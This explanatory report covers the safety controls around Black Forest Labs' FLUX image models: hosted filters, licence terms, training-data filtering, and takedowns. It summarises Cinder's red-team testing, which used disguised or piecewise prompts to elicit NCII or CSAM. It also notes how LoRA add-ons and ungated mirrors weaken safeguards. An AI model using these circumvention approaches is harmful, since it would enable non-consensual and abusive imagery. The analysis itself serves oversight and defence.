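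NVIDIA tells users of the [klein] model to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls, and to update them as risks change, so it evidently doesn't consider the Cosmos guardrail enough alone. The guardrail has a separate NVIDIA licence, so a company that downloads the whole package has to comply with both that licence and the terms for the FLUX weights.

Because of these differences, "FLUX blocked my prompt" is hard to diagnose without knowing the platform and its settings. The same poster might fail at BFL's default setting, pass on Replicate with the checker off, and fail again under NVIDIA's guardrail. Developers who switch platforms should repeat their moderation tests, even if the model's name stays the same.

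### Why ordinary customers may not resell the API

The poster developer can sell posters made with FLUX, but BFL's ordinary API terms don't allow the developer to sell other companies access to FLUX for use in their own products. BFL has a commercial motive for this restriction, since a reseller could buy images in bulk and compete with it for customers.

The ban also supports BFL's rules, which rely on developers to police their own end users. A reseller would add a layer of developers who had no contract with BFL and whose apps BFL might not know about. All their requests would reach BFL through the reseller's account. If one app produced abusive pictures, BFL could suspend that account and cut off every compliant app behind it, or leave it open and rely on the reseller to identify the app responsible.

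BFL can manage these problems with a partner by negotiating separate terms that BFL can enforce itself, as it can enforce Microsoft's terms. Some cases will be borderline, such as a poster company that lets cinemas embed its design tool in their websites. If the cinemas can send any prompt and use the images in their own products, the tool starts to look like a resold API, and the poster company should get BFL's permission first.

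What users can make with FLUX on a partner platform depends heavily on what the partner chooses to block. In August 2024, about two weeks after BFL's launch, Elon Musk's company xAI added FLUX.1 to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The Verge reported that month that the new image generator would make pictures of Taylor Swift in lingerie and of Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate, with a gun. xAI controlled the chatbot that received the prompts, so it could have refused them even if the model was able to produce the images. xAI replaced FLUX in Grok with its own image model, Aurora, in December 2024.

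Under BFL's current rules, a realistic picture of Swift in lingerie would probably need her documented consent, and the sexual content filter might catch it. The picture of Harris holding a gun is harder for a filter to catch. It could mislead voters and so break the Usage Policy, but it shows no blood or injury and doesn't clearly belong to any of the four categories BFL names.

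## What changes when the weights are downloaded

Suppose the greeting-card developer no longer wants to pay BFL for each image, so they download FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and run it on a rented server. The developer now has the model but none of the systems that BFL operates around it.

| Restriction | On BFL's servers | On hardware the user controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks on prompts and images | BFL runs them | The operator decides whether to run any |
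| Account bans | BFL can cut off access | The model works without a BFL account |
| C2PA metadata | BFL adds it | The operator has to add it |
| Contract | BFL's terms and the Usage Policy | Depends on the licence for the weights |
| Trained-in safeguards | Present in the model | Present until someone retrains the model |

### Filters, bans and labels

According to BFL's safety statement for FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], which appears in NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, developers can adjust some filters on BFL's servers, such as the one for gore. They cannot adjust or remove the filters for CSAM and NCII, which an outside firm, Hive, supplies.

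BFL includes separate filter programs in the FLUX.2 repositories for people who run the weights themselves. The filters check inputs and outputs for sexual material and protected content. The sample code on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the model's Hugging Face page, is for a popular software library and has no filtering step, so a developer who starts from that code has to add one.

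BFL can ban someone from its API, but the ban doesn't affect a model already on that person's computer. BFL also doesn't reliably know who has a copy. Hugging Face users must accept BFL's conditions before they download FLUX.2 [dev] or [klein] 9B from BFL's own pages. However, Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* offers the [dev] weights through an "ungated mirror", which keeps the same licence but has no acceptance step. BFL says it may contact "known deployers" of FLUX.2 [dev] at random to check that they filter or review images. Such a check could well reach a company with a public app but is unlikely to reach a hobbyist.

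Labelling also becomes the operator's job. BFL's code for running FLUX.2 includes an example of watermarking an image's pixels, and its repositories link to the C2PA standard. The Usage Policy bans removing provenance signals, but this does little to ensure labelling because it doesn't require an operator to add them. Any duty to label images from a self-hosted model has to come from the licence or the law.

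### What the licences require

| Licence | FLUX models | Use in a commercial app | Filtering duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX Non-Commercial License | FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein] 9B | No | Filter, or review images before distribution |
| Self-Hosted Commercial License | [dev] models | Yes, for a fee | Filter, or review images before distribution |
| Apache 2.0 | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Yes | None |

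Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows hobby projects, research, charitable work and non-production testing by businesses. It doesn't allow anything that earns revenue or serves end users, so the greeting-card app can't run on [klein] 9B under this licence even if the cards are free.

The user must either maintain filters against "unlawful or infringing content" or review outputs for such content before distributing or displaying them. Someone who chooses review and never distributes or displays the images can arguably comply without running a filter. BFL sets no error rate for filters and no qualifications for reviewers. It also requires users to disclose that AI made or altered an image, but only where the law requires disclosure.

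The licence's list of forbidden uses is shorter than the Usage Policy's. It covers military use, surveillance, biometric processing, CSAM, NCII and other unlawful or abusive activity, but has no separate ban on election campaigning. Users also promise not to circumvent BFL's protections or "enable functionality disabled by FLUX Model". Fine-tuning is permitted, so a user may train [klein] 9B to draw in a house style, but training it to produce content that BFL suppressed would probably breach the licence.

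The licence is unclear about whether users can sell the images they generate. One clause lets them use outputs "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)", except where the licence expressly prohibits it. Another forbids commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". BFL apparently intends to allow some sales, since the [dev] model card says outputs can be used commercially. An illustrator who plans to sell prints still has reason to be careful, because the licence counts use as non-commercial only if it brings in no direct or indirect payment.

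A breach ends the licence automatically, and BFL can also end it at any time by giving notice. The user must then stop using the model. If someone sues BFL over the user's images, the user has to pay, and BFL may take sole control of the defence.

The paid licence allows a business to build a [dev] model into its own app. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) listed a price of $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each further image. The customer has the same choice between filtering and review, but the *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) also let the company impose "reasonable" filters and provenance controls that it provides or endorses. The June 2025 terms for other countries gave it the same right without the word "reasonable". According to Black Forest Labs' index of its legal documents, the company revised those terms and its general Developer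 Terms on 4 August 2026.

BFL may withdraw a model at any time. Existing customers can normally keep using it while they pay, but they must delete it and any modified versions if BFL tells them to, even if they have broken no rule. Customers with a paid licence must also follow the Usage Policy, which applies through the Developer Terms.

FLUX 3 Image Klein comes under the FLUX Kommunity License, which BFL's launch post names but doesn't give the terms of. BFL also advertises commercial licences for self-hosting the model, with self-serve plans and custom contracts, which suggests that the free licence doesn't cover every commercial use. A developer shouldn't assume that it includes either the filtering duty of the Non-Commercial License or the freedoms of Apache 2.0. Before launching an app, the developer needs to check the licence file for any revenue or user limits, filtering duty, or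 clause that incorporates the Usage Policy.

### Does the Usage Policy bind Apache users?

Black Forest Labs wrote its Usage Policy to cover anyone who uses a FLUX model, a modified version or a derivative. Yet the company released [klein] 4B under Apache 2.0, which contains no list of forbidden uses. Apache 2.0 therefore allows a designer who downloads the 4B model to make an army recruiting poster with it, even though the Usage Policy forbids this.

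The model card lists things for which the model "may not be used", including harassment, deception and intimate images without consent. But BFL adds that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence, so the list is closer to a request than a rule. The same is true of BFL's statement that it "encourages" people who deploy the 4B model to use filters.

Elsewhere in the card, BFL applies the Non-Commercial License to non-commercial users of its weights, and the Usage Policy to API customers and commercial users of its weights under the paid terms. The card lists no usage policy for people who rely on Apache 2.0 alone.

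The designer therefore has a strong argument. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright license, provided that users who redistribute the model keep the required notices. Nothing in it lets the publisher prohibit more uses later by posting them on a website. The Usage Policy says that anyone who uses a FLUX model agrees to it, but a person who downloaded the 4B model and never saw the policy has done little to indicate agreement.

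BFL has a stronger case against its own customers. If the designer also has an API account, they have accepted the Developer Terms and, with them, the Usage Policy. A contract can forbid something that a copyright licence allows, so BFL could argue that the designer's agreement covers the 4B model too. It could then close the API account, though it would struggle to revoke the designer's right to run the 4B model.

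The Usage Policy probably doesn't bind someone who has only the Apache licence, but it may bind someone who has separately accepted BFL's terms. This affects lawful uses that BFL dislikes, such as the army poster. Criminal law and the EU's new prohibitions still apply to CSAM and NCII, whatever the software licence allows.

### What BFL trains into the weights

BFL first removes several categories of nude and pornographic images, along with known CSAM, from the training data. Removing the legal images matters because a model can combine things it learned separately. It might apply what it learned about nudity from lawful pictures of adults to a child or to a real person in a photograph.

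To find known CSAM, BFL works with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that combats child abuse images online. The IWF (2025) announced in March that BFL had joined as a member and gained access to its list of more than 2.7 million hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. BFL can hash each picture in its training data and discard any that match, without its staff having to look at them. The method can't recognise abuse images that nobody has catalogued, which is another reason to remove nudity more broadly.

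BFL released its first FLUX.1 weights seven months before the IWF's announcement, so that partnership can't explain how clean their training data was. People can still run those weights. Outsiders can't easily check the newer data, because BFL's *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes it only as a "proprietary mix" that the company filters for harmful and illegal content.

After the main training, BFL fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress particular concepts, both in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded photographs. When this fine-tuning works, the model may crop the picture or obscure part of it.

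These safeguards apply even to users who install no filter and have not read a licence. But like the hosted filters, they cover only a small part of the Usage Policy. For example, BFL describes no training against campaign posters or military advertising.

### What Cinder measured

Black Forest Labs hired Cinder to attack its five open-weight FLUX.2 models before release: [dev], and the standard and base versions of [klein] at 4B and 9B. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of the models, and ran the same evaluation on open-weight models from other companies. Black Forest Labs published the results in February 2026.

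The tests used about 3,800 prompts designed to elicit NCII or CSAM. Some were direct requests, while others disguised the request with indirect wording or harmless context, or described a forbidden picture in parts that were each acceptable. In the editing tests, Cinder supplied one or more images and asked the model to undress, alter or combine the people in them.

Human labellers then judged the images. For NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable, and for CSAM, apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame and other sexual or abusive features. This is better than using an automatic classifier alone, because a filter that misses a type of image would also miss it when used to score the results.

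BFL reported that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including models that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded. Fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of BFL's own models. The [klein] models, which BFL expects people to run locally more than any others, did best.

BFL published each model's failure rate relative to that of the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, but didn't publish the absolute rates. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's failure rate would fail on 50 of every 1,000 prompts if Hunyuan failed on 500, but on 5 if Hunyuan failed on 50. A company deciding whether to offer the model to the public would want to know which was closer to the truth.

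Reductions within this range would leave very different numbers of forbidden pictures. If an early version produced 100, a 77% reduction would leave 23 and a 98% reduction would leave 2. The comparison between companies is also a little uneven, because Cinder tested models that could both generate and edit images on both tasks, and tested the other models only on the one task they could do.

BFL paid for the tests, chose which models to release after seeing the results, and published the figures itself. A modest bias in the labelling probably wouldn't erase a tenfold gap, but an independent group would need the prompts and the absolute rates to check it. For FLUX 3 Image Klein, Move the Needle reports that BFL commissioned Cinder to evaluate both the base version and the faster distilled version, but gives no results.

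BFL also says that ordinary moderation can remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but moderation works only if the operator runs a filter, so it would do little to stop someone who intends to misuse the model at home.

### Altered models

Cinder tested the models as BFL released them. BFL acknowledges that the evaluation couldn't directly measure how well the safeguards withstand deliberate modification. This is a serious gap because one of the main reasons to publish weights is to let people modify the model.

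Much of this modification uses LoRAs, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without replacing all its weights. Most are harmless. A card company, for example, might train one on its own illustrations. Others enable a model to reproduce a particular person's face, or are meant to restore content that the developer suppressed.

BFL expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models, because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power. Filtering the training data should help, since a model trained on little nudity has less for an attacker to recover. But BFL also designs its base models to be cheap to fine-tune, and presents FLUX 3 Image Klein's small size as an advantage for people who want to adapt it. The extra effort might deter casual users but barely slow down determined ones, and Cinder's figures don't measure how much effort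 is needed.

Researchers have found independent evidence that people misuse add-ons for FLUX. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute studied the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 downloadable variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, including variants built on Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and the descriptions of many indicated that they were meant for making intimate images.

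The study appeared six months before BFL released FLUX.2, so it doesn't show that anyone has broken that model's safeguards. Its count begins 21 months before FLUX existed, so Stable Diffusion probably accounts for much of the total. The researchers counted files without testing what each could produce. Still, the study shows that demand is large and that people will share such files openly on well-known sites. It also points to a problem that data filtering can't solve, since an add-on can enable a model to reproduce a face that was never in BFL's training data.

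### Takedowns and copies that remain

BFL responds by limiting distribution. It monitors the open developer community and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models, escalating them if necessary. It also relies on Hugging Face and Civitai to remove add-ons intended for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and says both are improving their moderation.

Removing a harmful add-on from a popular website should do some good, because people are less likely to find it if they have to search private chat groups than if they can type a celebrity's name into the site. But a takedown removes only the copy on that site, and anyone who has already downloaded the file can upload it elsewhere or share it privately.

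BFL's legal position also depends on the model. If someone adapts [klein] 9B to make NCII, they breach the Non-Commercial License and lose their right to use or share the model, so BFL can object as the copyright owner. Apache 2.0 lets people modify and redistribute the 4B model for any purpose. BFL would probably have to rely on the website's rules or on laws against the content to act against a harmful version of that model.

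BFL accepts that it cannot fully withdraw a model after release, even if it discovers a vulnerability. The weights run without contacting BFL, so it cannot disable them remotely. Deleting its own Hugging Face page would leave Unsloth's mirror and every privately stored copy in place. Hugging Face counted about 229,000 downloads of the 4B base model in one month, and although one user may account for several of these, BFL could not trace them all. BFL can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.
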